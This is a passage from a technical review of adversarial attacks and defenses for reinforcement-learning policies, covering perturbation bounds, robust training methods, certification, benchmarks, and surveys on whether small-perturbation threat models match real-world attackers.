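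A best policy does exist once the probabilities of the starting states are known, and Kaplowitz and colleagues provide an algorithm that approximates it. Giving memory to both the agent and the attacker can help either side. In a small game that Kaplowitz and colleagues constructed, it lowered the agent's value from 0.25 to 0. In a 12-step version of the Atari game Freeway, it raised the agent's value from 0.759 to 0.817, compared with 0.857 without an attacker. The researchers had to make the starting screen uncertain for this test because, with the usual start, the agent could play a fixed sequence of moves without looking at the screen, which made it immune to the attack.

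Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* that states with no best policy are extremely rare in complex tasks. They consider an attacker who can present only states with the same best action as the true state. The ordinary optimal policy remains optimal against this attacker, so robustness need not reduce normal performance. A trained network can still fail because it only approximates that policy.

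This assumption is plausible when a Pong screen changes by a thousandth, because the ball stays where it was. It is less plausible for a car that relies on position measurements, because a small error near a wall can change which way the car should steer.

### How much value can the attacker take away?

Zhang and colleagues also limit the harm to a given policy, using the total variation distance D between two sets of action probabilities. For a finite set of actions, this is half the sum of the absolute differences. If an attack changes the probabilities of turning left and right from 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.59 and 0.41, D is 0.01. Let V(s) be the policy's normal value, D* the largest distance that any allowed perturbation can cause in any state, and Rmax the largest absolute reward for one step. Then, for every state s,

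V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · Rmax · D*.

With γ = 0.99, the fraction is 0.99/0.0001 = 9,900, so the constant is 2 × 9,901 = 19,802 times Rmax. If an attack can shift the action probabilities by just 0.01, the bound on the loss is 198 Rmax. Returns must lie between −100 Rmax and 100 Rmax, so the largest possible loss is 200 Rmax. If rewards are never negative, the largest possible loss is 100 Rmax, and the bound gives no information.

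To guarantee a loss of at most 10 Rmax, a designer would have to keep D* below about 0.0005. The requirement is stricter for policies with a higher discount factor. At the racing drone's discount factor of 0.997, the constant is about 221,600 times Rmax, so the bound allows nearly the largest possible loss when D* is only 0.003.

The bound is often loose, but an attack's small effects at each step can still compound into a large loss. Suppose a drone earns a reward of 1 for each step in the air and nothing once it crashes, and an attack raises its chance of crashing from zero to 1% per step. With γ = 0.99, its value falls from 100 to about 50. That loss is well below the bound of 198, but it is half of what the drone could earn.

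For a policy that always picks its top-ranked action, D* is either 0 or 1. The bound then guarantees no loss if no allowed perturbation changes an action, but it is not useful if even one does.

A designer who wanted to use the bound as assurance would also need to certify a limit on D* across every state and every allowed observation. The bound has been more useful for motivating the state-adversarial regularization described earlier.

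A designer can also start by choosing how much loss is acceptable. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) defines the problem of finding the largest change in observation probabilities that a policy can tolerate before its value falls by more than that amount. In one version the change stays the same throughout, and in another it can depend on what has happened so far. A policy can tolerate no larger a change in the second version, because that version also includes every change allowed in the first.

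### Attacks on actions and dynamics

The SA-MDP covers only attacks on observations. An attacker might instead change the agent's action after it has chosen one, or change the dynamics, meaning how the environment responds. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, illustrate the differences with a self-driving car:

| What the attacker changes | Example |
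|---|---|
| Observation | The car's sensors give false readings, but the traffic is unchanged |
| Action | The car chooses one steering angle, and a slightly different angle reaches the wheels |
| State before the action | Nearby vehicles shift after the car decides to change lanes but before it does so |
| Transition | Nearby vehicles change speed during the manoeuvre |
| State after the action | Nearby vehicles shift before the car makes its next decision |

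Schott and colleagues count all of these, except the attack on observations, as changes to the dynamics because they alter the effect of the car's decision. Unlike a false observation, a vehicle that moves into the car's path can endanger the car even if the car sees it and responds correctly.

Robust MDPs, an older model, address changes in dynamics. The agent sees the true state, but an adversary picks the worst transition probabilities from an allowed set. Zhang and colleagues consider this model better suited to changes in physical properties, such as a robot's mass or the length of its parts. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) combines attacks on observations, actions, true states and rewards in one framework, where the attacker again solves their own MDP.

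Protection against one kind of attack may not help against another. In the three-state example, tossing a coin guarantees a return of 50 however the attacker alters the observations. But an attacker who can replace the agent's action after the toss can always choose the action that earns nothing, which reduces every policy's return to zero. An opponent in a shared environment can also change the true state through its own ordinary moves, without tampering with the victim's sensors or motors.

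## What does a defense against bounded perturbations guarantee?

Most defenses are supported by tests showing that the policy kept a certain return under the attacks researchers tried. A few have a proven upper limit on the harm that any attack within a stated budget can do. Both kinds of claim hold only for a particular perturbation set, and an attacker who can use perturbations outside that set may do far more damage.

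### Penalizing changes in the action

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues turned their bound on lost value into a training method. The bound is small if the policy's action probabilities barely change within B(s), so the method penalizes changes in those probabilities. For each state the agent visits, it searches B(s) for the observation that changes the action most. Training then adjusts the network to reduce that change while still raising the return.

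The penalty depends on the type of policy. A PPO policy for a simulated robot outputs the mean μ(s) of a normal distribution over motor commands. For a single command with variance σ², the penalty in state s is

½ max (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))² / σ², with the maximum over all ŝ in B(s).

For a DQN, the penalty grows as another action's Q-value approaches or exceeds the preferred action's anywhere in B(s). It stops falling once the preferred action leads by a small fixed margin everywhere in B(s).

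The search for the worst ŝ cannot follow the gradient from s, because the penalty is at its minimum there and the gradient is zero. For PPO, one solution is to add noise to the gradient steps. Another is convex relaxation, which replaces each nonlinear unit in the network with simple upper and lower bounds to limit how much the action can change. The same calculation can prove that no perturbation within the budget changes a particular action.

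The table shows results for DQN policies on Atari games with an l∞ budget of 1/255. "Gradient search" and "convex relaxation" are two ways to compute the penalty during training.

| Game and training | Score, no attack | Score under attack | Actions proved unchangeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, undefended | 21.0 | −21.0 | 0% |
| Pong, gradient search | 21.0 | 21.0 | 0% |
| Pong, convex relaxation | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
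| Freeway, undefended | 34.0 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Freeway, gradient search | 33.9 | 23.7 | 0% |
| Freeway, convex relaxation | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist, convex relaxation | 1,235 | 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner, convex relaxation | 44,638 | 44,732 | 47.5% |

Both defended Pong policies kept a perfect score under attack, but only one has a proof that no attacker within the perturbation budget could have changed any of its actions in the test episodes. That policy's score in those episodes is therefore guaranteed. In RoadRunner, the attack did no measurable damage, but more than half of the actions have no such proof.

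A proof for 98.4% of actions does not guarantee 98.4% of the score. One altered action can take the game into a situation that the test episodes never reached, where nobody has checked any actions. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a certified reward was impossible for most reinforcement learning tasks.

On simulated robots, the policies could be evaluated only by their performance against five attacks. With a perturbation budget of 0.075, the return of an undefended humanoid fell from 5,271 to 884, while a humanoid trained with the penalty fell only from 6,624 to 6,074. The one-legged hopper gained much less from the penalty, with a return of 1,403 under attack compared with 734 for the undefended version. Ordinary adversarial training failed badly in these tests. A humanoid attacked on half of its training steps had a return of only 234 even when it was not under attack.

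### Training against a learned attacker

The returns under attack in those robot tests are the lowest that five attacks achieved, and a better attack could lower them. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, by several of the same researchers, describes a better attack. A neural network takes the true state as input and outputs a perturbation, which the software clips to the allowed size. Training the network by reinforcement learning requires running the victim policy many times, but doesn't require its gradients.

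On a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, a policy trained with the 2020 penalty earned a reward of 3,412 under the strongest earlier attack and 2,511 under the learned attack, with the same perturbation budget of 0.15 for both. An undefended policy's reward fell from 268 to −872 because the learned attack made the robot move in the wrong direction.

The defense, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), trains the policy against this attacker. The two take turns learning, with one held fixed while the other learns. The policy also has a memory, since earlier observations can help it work out what a fixed attacker is hiding.

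One example of the value of memory is an agent on a small grid that stores its values in a table and uses no neural network. An attacker who misreports the agent's position by one square can repeatedly steer it into traps. A policy with a memory of eight internal states almost eliminates the damage. Making a network's output smoother cannot fix this kind of weakness, because the agent needs a different strategy.

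The next table gives the average return without an attack, followed by the lowest average return under any of the attacks tried.

| Training | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 |
| 2020 penalty | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 |
| ATLA with memory | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 |
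| ATLA with memory and a penalty | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 |

The combination did best under attack on all four robots, though its lead on Walker2d is far smaller than the variation between episodes. The penalty alone halved HalfCheetah's normal return, and the combination reduced it by much less.

The testing was unusually thorough. For each method, the researchers trained 21 agents, attacked each with hundreds of adversaries and reported results for the agent with median robustness. These results still do not guarantee robustness, because a neural network trained for a limited time only approximates the strongest attacker. This is why the researchers put "optimal" in quotation marks.

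### Certifying the return

Researchers could prove guarantees about total return once they stopped requiring every action to stay the same. In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021), the agent adds fresh Gaussian noise to each observation before passing it to the policy. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's change, the noisy observations are statistically similar with and without the attack. This limits how much the attacker can shift the probability of a high-return episode, even if many individual actions change.

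Let p be the probability that the noisy policy's return reaches some threshold when there is no attack. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker's changes over the whole episode have a combined l2 size of at most B, the probability under attack is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Suppose a policy keeps a pole balanced for 150 steps in 95% of noisy runs, and both σ and B are 0.2. Since Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645, the guaranteed probability is Φ(0.645), or about 74%. If the policy earns one point per step, its average return is at least 111 under any attack within the budget. Doubling B to 0.4 lowers the guaranteed probability to 36%.

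The attacker may choose each change after seeing the observations, states and actions so far. Earlier certificates for images assumed a single change to a single input. Kumar and colleagues therefore had to extend the Neyman-Pearson lemma to cover an attacker who adapts during the episode. The lemma is a classical result on how well any test can tell two distributions apart.

The budget B covers the whole episode, so it is much stricter than it may look. If an attacker spreads a total l2 change of 0.2 evenly over 200 steps, each observation can change by only 0.014. An Atari attacker might instead change every pixel of each new 84 by 84 frame by 1/255, the per-frame budget in the Pong example. Each frame's change then has an l2 size of 0.33, and the total over 1,000 frames is about 10.4. To get the 74% guarantee against this attacker, the agent would need noise with a standard deviation of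 about 10, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, which would make the game unreadable to any policy.

*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends this approach to l1 limits on observations and to l0 limits on actions, where the attacker may change up to a set number of the agent's choices. In its experiments, adding noise improved robustness up to a point, but too much lowered the reward. The guarantee applies only to the noisy policy, so removing the noise to recover performance also loses the guarantee.

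### A detector that the attacker did not know about

*Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2017) proposes detecting attacks with a second network that predicts the current frame from the last few frames and actions. The policy computes action probabilities from both the observed frame and the predicted one. If the two sets of probabilities differ by more than a threshold, the system reports an attack and acts on the predicted frame instead.

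The method worked well on five Atari games with an l∞ budget of 0.003. It compared favourably with three detectors designed for image classifiers, and the agents kept good scores even when the attacker altered a large share of the frames. Lin and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the policy's parameters but did not know about the detector, so the experiment was not a worst-case test.

Suppose the predicted frame gives probabilities of 0.40 for moving up, 0.35 for staying still and 0.25 for moving down, and the detector responds when the absolute differences from these probabilities add up to more than 0.5. An attacker who ignores the detector might change the probabilities to 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. The differences add up to 1.10, so the detector responds. An attacker who knows about the detector could aim for 0.37, 0.38 and 0.25. The policy then stays still rather than moving up, but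 the differences add up to only 0.06, so the detector does not respond.

The detector might still be useful if it restricted attackers to such close decisions. Lin and colleagues also argued that an attacker who wanted to corrupt the prediction would have to start several frames early, which would make the attack easier to spot. Both arguments are plausible, but the experiments tested neither. Lin and colleagues described defense against an attacker who knows about the detector as an open problem.

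### Two benchmarks from 2026

*ARB4WM* measures how much an attacker's knowledge of the defense matters for agents that use a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will develop. It covers four such agents on 20 simulated control tasks, with white-box attacks under an l∞ limit. On eight of the tasks, it also tests defenses that process the images before the agent sees them. JPEG compression and median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, recovered the most performance against an unaware attacker, but they lost more of their benefit than added noise did once the attacker accounted for them. Added noise helped little even against an unaware attacker, and sometimes made the agent perform worse.

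The benchmark also shows why testing with one attack is not enough. For each of the 80 combinations of agent and task, the researchers recorded which of five attack objectives did the most damage. Lowering the agent's estimate of future reward did the most damage in 32 cases, and making its choice of action more random did so in 28. Pushing its action probabilities as far as possible from normal did so in only 12. A developer who tested with that attack alone would usually overestimate robustness.

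*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested 192 combinations of agent, attack and defense on a lunar lander and a highway driving task. All the defenses process the observation before it reaches the policy. The table shows some of the results, averaged over perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.05. A value of 1.0 matches the undefended agent without an attack. SAC is another training algorithm, and PGD is the repeated form of FGSM.

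| Defense | Lander, DQN, under FGSM | Lander, SAC, under PGD | Highway, SAC, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Average of the last three observations | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Rounding to 16 levels | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.98 |
| Clipping unusual values | −0.45 | −0.85 | 0.30 |
| Detecting and replacing suspicious inputs | −2.02 | −0.63 | 0.17 |

The detector did far more harm than the attacks it was meant to stop. Averaging helped the lander but nearly halved the performance of a highway agent that the attacks had barely affected, so Mohan and colleagues' own results do not support their description of averaging as consistently strong.

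The attacks in RoAd-RL target the policy alone and do not account for the defense, so even the good results may be too optimistic. The benchmark also limits perturbations by l∞ norm for agents that choose from a list of actions and by l2 norm for agents with continuous controls. For the lander's eight sensor readings, an l∞ budget of 0.05 allows changes with an l2 size of up to 0.14. The SAC lander therefore faced a more tightly limited attacker than the DQN lander, so the table does not compare the two algorithms fairly.

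### Acting on the worst possible state

*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) examines an agent that keeps a list of every state it could be in, given its observations and actions so far. After each observation, the agent removes any state too far from that observation to have produced it. After each action, it works out which states could follow from those still on the list. To choose an action, it finds each action's lowest Q-value over the listed states, then takes the action whose lowest value is highest.

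The original method applied this caution both during training and when the deployed agent chose actions. Venkatesh and colleagues tested the two separately and found that most of the protection came from choosing actions cautiously after deployment. A developer who trains the agent cautiously but deploys an ordinary policy to save computation therefore loses most of the protection. The cautious rule took between 2.3 and 34 times as long per decision, but even the slowest version took only about a millisecond.

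The experiment, run on a five-by-five grid, measured how much the attacker's knowledge matters. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the gold, lost 10 for hitting a bomb and lost 1 for each step. The cautious agent averaged −159 against attackers who could not see its list of possible states, and −435 against attackers with the same budget who could.

The agent did even worse with no attacker, averaging −687, while an ordinary agent averaged 7. About 70% of the first agent's attack-free episodes ran to the 1,000-step limit, because the list usually still contained three or four squares and the agent was too cautious to head for the gold. The attacker's budget of one square is large on such a small map. On a continuous version of the grid with a smaller budget, the cautious agent averaged 3.7 without an attack, compared with 4.1 for the ordinary agent. Under a search-based attack, the cautious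 agent averaged 2.0 and the ordinary agent −20.8.

Venkatesh and colleagues acknowledge that the agent must know the attacker's budget, or an upper limit on it, and that the continuous versions of their method also need an exact model of the environment. They tested only attacks that stayed within the budget, and they did not compare the method with ATLA or the 2020 penalty.

### Just outside the budget

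A defense that relies on a known budget can fail abruptly when an attacker exceeds it. Suppose the cautious agent assumes that no reading is off by more than 0.05, and an attacker changes one by 0.06. The agent then rules out the true state and plans for situations it is not in.

Larger budgets also reduced returns in the cart-and-pole experiments, where the maximum return is 500. In a small test on two trained agents, the attacker altered only the pole's sensor readings. The cautious agents earned the full 500 at a budget of 0.05, but their average fell to 140 at 0.10 and to 9 at 0.15.

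Training can specialize a policy to one attack strength. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* reports that HalfCheetah policies trained against l2 attacks of a single strength resisted that strength but did much less well against significantly weaker or stronger attacks. Training with random strengths gave broader protection.

The paper's own method adjusts the attack strength to the situation. An agent crossing a narrow bridge may have no chance if the attacker hides everything, so it learns nothing from the attempt, but it could recover from the same attack on open ground. The method trains a network to predict the return at each attack strength, then favours strengths at which the agent can still achieve a chosen fraction α of the gap between its return under the strongest attack and its normal return.

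Suppose the normal return from some state is 100 and the return under the strongest attack is 20. With α = 0.6, the policy should still be able to get a return of at least 20 + 0.6 × (100 − 20) = 68 under attack. Policies trained with α = 0.6 did better than those trained with fixed or random attack strengths, with and without an attack. However, the experiments covered only one simulated robot, with three training runs per setting, and only attacks on observations.

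#### Another norm

A guarantee for one norm gives little protection under another. For the Pong policy with proved actions, the proof covers l∞ changes of up to 1/255, which can have an l2 size of up to 0.66. An attacker with an l2 budget of 0.66 could put the whole change into one value, which is 168 times the l∞ limit. The largest l2 budget for which the proof covers every attack is 1/255.

#### Brightness, rotation and changes of meaning

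Everyday changes to a camera image can far exceed the budget, and the Pong proof does not cover changes that do. Brightening every pixel by 2% of the full range changes each by about five times the Pong limit, although a person would see the same game. Rotating the picture slightly can move the edge of a white paddle onto a black pixel, which changes that pixel by the full range.

An attacker might also want to change what the image shows. Venkatesh and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sun, Liu, Ding and Zheng, which found that norm-limited attacks often fail to do this. That study used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to alter observations in ways that do change their meaning. Venkatesh and colleagues exclude such attacks from their threat model and say that their results do not apply to them.

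### Reading a robustness figure as a security claim

The HalfCheetah agent trained with ATLA, memory and a penalty had an average return of 4,806 against the most damaging attacker the researchers found that could change every sensor reading by up to 0.15 at every step. The worst possible return within that budget may be lower, because the figure comes from testing attacks and not from a proof.

To use this figure for a real robot, an engineer would first have to convert the budget into physical units. The budget applies to rescaled sensor readings, so 0.15 might mean a fraction of a degree for one joint and several degrees for another. The engineer would then need to ask whether the attacker has to affect all the sensors at once. An attack that changes a single joint reading by 0.30 is outside the tested set, even if it leaves the other readings unchanged.

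The attacker's knowledge also matters. The learned attackers were a demanding test because they had trained against the finished policy. A similar figure from RoAd-RL would be weaker evidence, because those attackers ignored the defense. The engineer should also check the return without an attack, which was 6,157 for this agent and 7,117 for the undefended one. If attacks are rare, losing 960 on every ordinary run could add up to more return than the defense saves.

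## Does the small-perturbation assumption describe real attackers?

The small-perturbation assumption does not describe real attackers in most cases researchers have examined. People who attack systems that use machine learning usually either cannot reach the raw input or can change it by much more than a small perturbation. The assumption fits better when an attacker has taken over a sensor or data link and wants to stay unnoticed. Even then, the norm of a perturbation is a poor guide to whether a defender would notice it.

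### What an attacker is free to change

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by the inputs they can present to a model. The table lists their five "action spaces", with an example of each.

| Action space | What the attacker may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Alter a given input so slightly that nobody can tell | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Alter a given input in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
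| Non-suspicious input | Present anything that looks genuine to a person | Wearing a disguise past face-recognition cameras while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | Present anything that delivers a particular payload | Sending spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | Present anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognizes its owner's face |

People who watch a pirated boxing match want the attacker to succeed. They will put up with cropped edges or a recording of a television screen, so the attacker has no reason to hide changes to the video from them.

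Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system whose attacker would need to make a change indistinguishable from the original input, and found none. A subtle change can help an attacker, for instance by delaying discovery, but an attacker who can't succeed with one can make a bigger change or start from a different input. Yet more than fifty papers on defenses set rules for the attacker closest to those in the first row of the table, where the attacker receives a random input and may change it by at most ε.

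A norm does not measure indistinguishability well either, because a barely noticeable change, such as the one-pixel shift mentioned earlier, can have a large norm. If a white paddle two pixels wide and eight pixels tall moves sideways by one pixel on a black screen, eight pixels turn white and eight turn black. The change has an l∞ norm of 1, the largest possible, and an l2 norm of 4, about 24 times the l2 budget of 0.168 in the Atari experiments.

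Papers on defenses often describe an attacker who alters a stop sign slightly to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this attacker could knock the sign over instead. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning, and it works in any light and from any angle. A subtle alteration takes expertise and may not fool the model in a particular car. Wind also knocks signs over, so a car's designers already have to plan for missing signs.

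#### Attacking without changing anything

Gilmer and colleagues suggest checking a defense against the "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and waits for an ordinary input that the model gets wrong. Many defenses increase the model's errors on ordinary inputs, which makes this attack easier.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed in the same paper. He argued that security depends less on how common errors are than on whether an attacker can find and repeat them. FGSM finds an error near almost any input to an undefended classifier, so an attacker doesn't have to wait for one to occur. He proposed weighting the error rates with and without an attack by how often attackers are likely to appear. In one comparison of image classifiers, a defended model was worth using only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time.

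The same calculation works for the HalfCheetah policies described earlier. The best defense lowers average return by 960 points on normal runs and raises it by 5,466 under the worst attack tested, so it increases the overall average if attacks affect more than about 15% of runs. An owner who fears a single disastrous run might choose the defense even if attacks were much rarer, because this calculation considers only average return.

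### What researchers found inside deployed systems

Evtimov, Cui and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) after studying deployed systems with millions of users. Most of the team worked at Microsoft Research and had full access to the systems. They found that most relevant attackers cannot make small, precise changes to a model's input, and that nothing limits attackers to such changes.

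Customers of a cloud image-recognition service can alter individual pixels, but they can also upload a different picture. In many other systems, an attacker cannot alter the pixels directly and would have to project a false image or make a misleading object. When researchers tested such objects on video, the effect appeared in some frames but not in others.

Attacks seldom succeeded the first time, even when the attacker knew every software component and all the model's parameters. Many of the weaknesses were in ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, and neither making each model more accurate nor defending against small perturbations would fix them.

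Evtimov and colleagues present these findings as general lessons and do not name the systems or count the attacks, so readers cannot judge how typical the systems were. Still, the team could inspect real products from the inside, which few academic researchers can do.

### Does failing the small-perturbation test predict failure in practice?

Carlini and colleagues, who also include Goodfellow, defend norm limits in their 2019 guidelines because the limits are precise. They agree that resisting small perturbations does not show that a model can resist realistic attackers. They argue that failure is more informative, because a model that fails against small perturbations will "almost certainly" fail against realistic attacks too.

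One way to test the small-perturbation assumption is to compare two sets of inputs. The norm ball B(s) contains every input within the perturbation budget in state s, and P(s) contains every input that a particular attacker can produce in that state. A harmful input in B(s) threatens the system directly only if it is also in P(s). Usually neither set contains the other. For example, B(s) includes images with brightness values between the steps that an 8-bit camera can record, which no object in front of the camera can produce. P(s) may include the view from a camera with a bag over it, which is far outside B(s).

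#### Two steering controllers

A hypothetical vehicle steers by two brightness readings, one from each side of the road, both normally 0.5. Controller A subtracts the right reading from the left and multiplies the result by 200 to get a steering angle in degrees. Controller B adds the readings, subtracts 1 and multiplies the result by 20. A steering error of more than 2 degrees takes the vehicle off the road.

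The small-perturbation test allows each reading to change by up to 0.01. The real attacker has a floodlight that raises both readings by the same amount, up to 0.3.

| | Largest error in the test | Largest error from the floodlight |
|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 4 degrees | 0 degrees |
| Controller B | 0.4 degrees | 12 degrees |

Controller A fails the test but is immune to the floodlight, so the claim by Carlini and colleagues is not logically necessary. Controller B has the opposite results. If the attacker gets a second floodlight and can brighten each side separately, controller A's error can reach 60 degrees, so its test failure was a useful warning.

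#### When the implication holds

The implication holds if the attacker can write any values into the policy's input, because P(s) then contains all of B(s). It probably also holds if the attacker can vary the scene in many independent ways. Failure within a small norm ball shows that the model is very sensitive to some changes, and an attacker with more options is more likely to cause one of them. This is reasonable to expect for a network with thousands of inputs, but nobody has proved it.

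The implication can fail if the inputs depend on one another. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes this point about programs that look for intruders in network traffic. If a connection carries 10 packets and 5,000 bytes, the average packet has 500 bytes. An attack that raises only the average to 510 describes a connection that cannot exist. Malware writers face a similar constraint. According to *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), they can use gradients to choose changes to a program's measured features, provided they can then build a program with those features.

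In the Atari experiments, 8-bit encoding would erase Huang and colleagues' perturbations but not the larger ones that Tekgul and colleagues used later. Both did serious damage, so in this case testing with perturbations that could not occur in 8-bit images did predict vulnerability to ones that could.

#### Passing the test says much less

Gilmer and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits trained to resist l∞ perturbations of up to 0.3. Other researchers had tried to break this defense within that limit and failed. Gilmer and colleagues instead changed only the background around each digit, by any amount that left the digit readable to a person, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. They also drew a line at a random angle across the image. This attack needed no knowledge of the model and took a median of six attempts to cause a mistake.

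Passing the test is strong evidence only if B(s) contains everything the attacker can produce. The floodlight attacker would meet this condition if the lamp could raise the readings by no more than 0.01.

### Where a small budget makes sense

A limit on sensor error can satisfy that condition even when there is no attacker. If a manufacturer guarantees that each reading from a distance sensor is within 2 centimetres of the truth, the possible errors form an l∞ ball with a budget of 2 centimetres. A proof that covers this ball covers every combination of errors within the specification, but not the errors of a sensor that is broken or blinded by sunlight. The proof may also be too cautious, because random errors tend to cancel out and rarely combine in the most harmful way.

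Another reason to study small perturbations is to measure how differently people and machines make decisions. Carlini and colleagues note that some models match human accuracy on ordinary inputs but do no better than random guessing after changes that would hardly affect a person. Gilmer and colleagues accept this as a scientific motive and object only when researchers present the work as security research.

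Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended norm-limited attacks as a toy problem and hoped that solutions would carry over to other problems. A slightly altered picture should keep its original label, so experimenters can score thousands of altered pictures without having people relabel them. By 2018, according to Gilmer and colleagues, the best defenses essentially optimized the toy problem's metric and did not seem to work against other kinds of attack.

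The real attacker who comes closest to fitting the small-perturbation assumption has already compromised a sensor, a data link or the software that processes the data. Fan and colleagues assumed such an attacker in their robot trial. This attacker can change each number by exactly 0.01, but can also send a blank image or replay yesterday's recording. The attacker needs to keep changes small only if a person or program is checking the data and would respond to larger ones.

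The right budget for this attacker therefore depends on the check. If a monitor raises an alarm when the robot's measured speed differs from a second sensor's reading by more than 0.05, a budget of 0.05 for the measured speed is realistic. Without a monitor, there is no reason to expect the attacker to stay within any budget.

### What practitioners and incident records show

In *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 people who worked with machine learning at European start-ups. Seven doubted that real attackers had the motive or the ability to carry out the attacks researchers study. One interviewee, who worked in cybersecurity, had seen criminals commit partly automated fraud by exploiting gaps in AI systems, but thought the criminals had probably never heard of adversarial machine learning.

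A larger survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), gives a rough idea of how often practitioners notice attacks. Of the 139 practitioners who answered, 24 said that someone or something had circumvented their AI systems. Only five described an attack on machine learning itself. Two of these attacks corrupted training, and three were evasion, the category that includes small perturbations.

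None of the three evasion reports clearly describes a small perturbation. In one, people flooded a recruitment system to improve their job search. In the other two, image-recognition errors led autonomous vehicles to plan dangerous paths, but the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. Another practitioner, outside this group of five, reported an attacker who intercepted data between two workflows. The researchers did not count this as an attack on machine learning, but such interception would give an attacker the kind of access that small-perturbation attacks often require.

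The survey probably missed some attacks, because the effect of a successful small perturbation can look like an ordinary mistake. The survey is also weak evidence about learned policies, since only 6.5% of respondents used reinforcement learning.

#### What outsiders can reach

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues later surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), asking what people outside the company could access. Only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders both access to the model and the ability to submit inputs, which a white-box evasion attack requires, while 34.6% gave them the access needed for a black-box attack.

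Many black-box attacks also need to query the model repeatedly. The table compares the number of queries that practitioners allow with the number that 11 published attacks need. Another 19.1% of respondents did not answer.

| Queries | Practitioners who allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 0 |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
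| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| No limit | 15.6% | – |

Most of the attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries. Almost 29% of respondents allow at least 100, so these attacks are possible against a minority of systems. SEBA, the black-box attack on Atari policies described earlier, made 400,000 queries, which at most about 17% of respondents would allow.

These figures cover only the access officially given to outsiders. They exclude employees, intruders and anyone who buys a product and takes it apart, so the true exposure could be greater. They also don't measure how many of the accessible systems would fail under attack.

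#### Looking for attacks that have happened

For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incidents involving adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a cybersecurity company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, the company's detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 pages.

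Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small sample of the rest and found evasion techniques known for decades. They also studied a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

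Despite their paper's title, the researchers say they "cannot prove" that real attackers never compute gradients. A database of public reports would miss any attack the victim never noticed or chose not to disclose. Catalogues can also exaggerate the danger. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a well-known catalogue of "real-world" attacks. In some, academics had attacked a real product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. In others, the attack would not have achieved a real attacker's goals.

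An attacker can also make small changes without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) acknowledges that a real attacker might try random changes and keep the most effective. The lack of gradient attacks in the records therefore does not rule out small-perturbation attacks. Evidence that attackers use simpler methods is strong for spam, phishing and malware, where many attackers make money, but there is little evidence of any kind about attacks on deployed robots or vehicles.

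### Measuring stealth by what a detector could notice

If an attacker makes small changes to avoid detection, a threat model would be more direct if it limited how detectable the attack is. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) proposes this for attacks on policies. A policy sees a sequence of observations, and a series of small changes can make that sequence physically impossible, which could reveal the attack.

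For example, a cart at position 0.10 metres is moving right at 0.5 metres per second. A fiftieth of a second later it is at 0.11 metres, but an attacker who can shift the reported position by up to 0.05 metres reports 0.06. The cart now seems to have jumped left while moving right. A program that checks readings against the physics of the cart could flag this at once.

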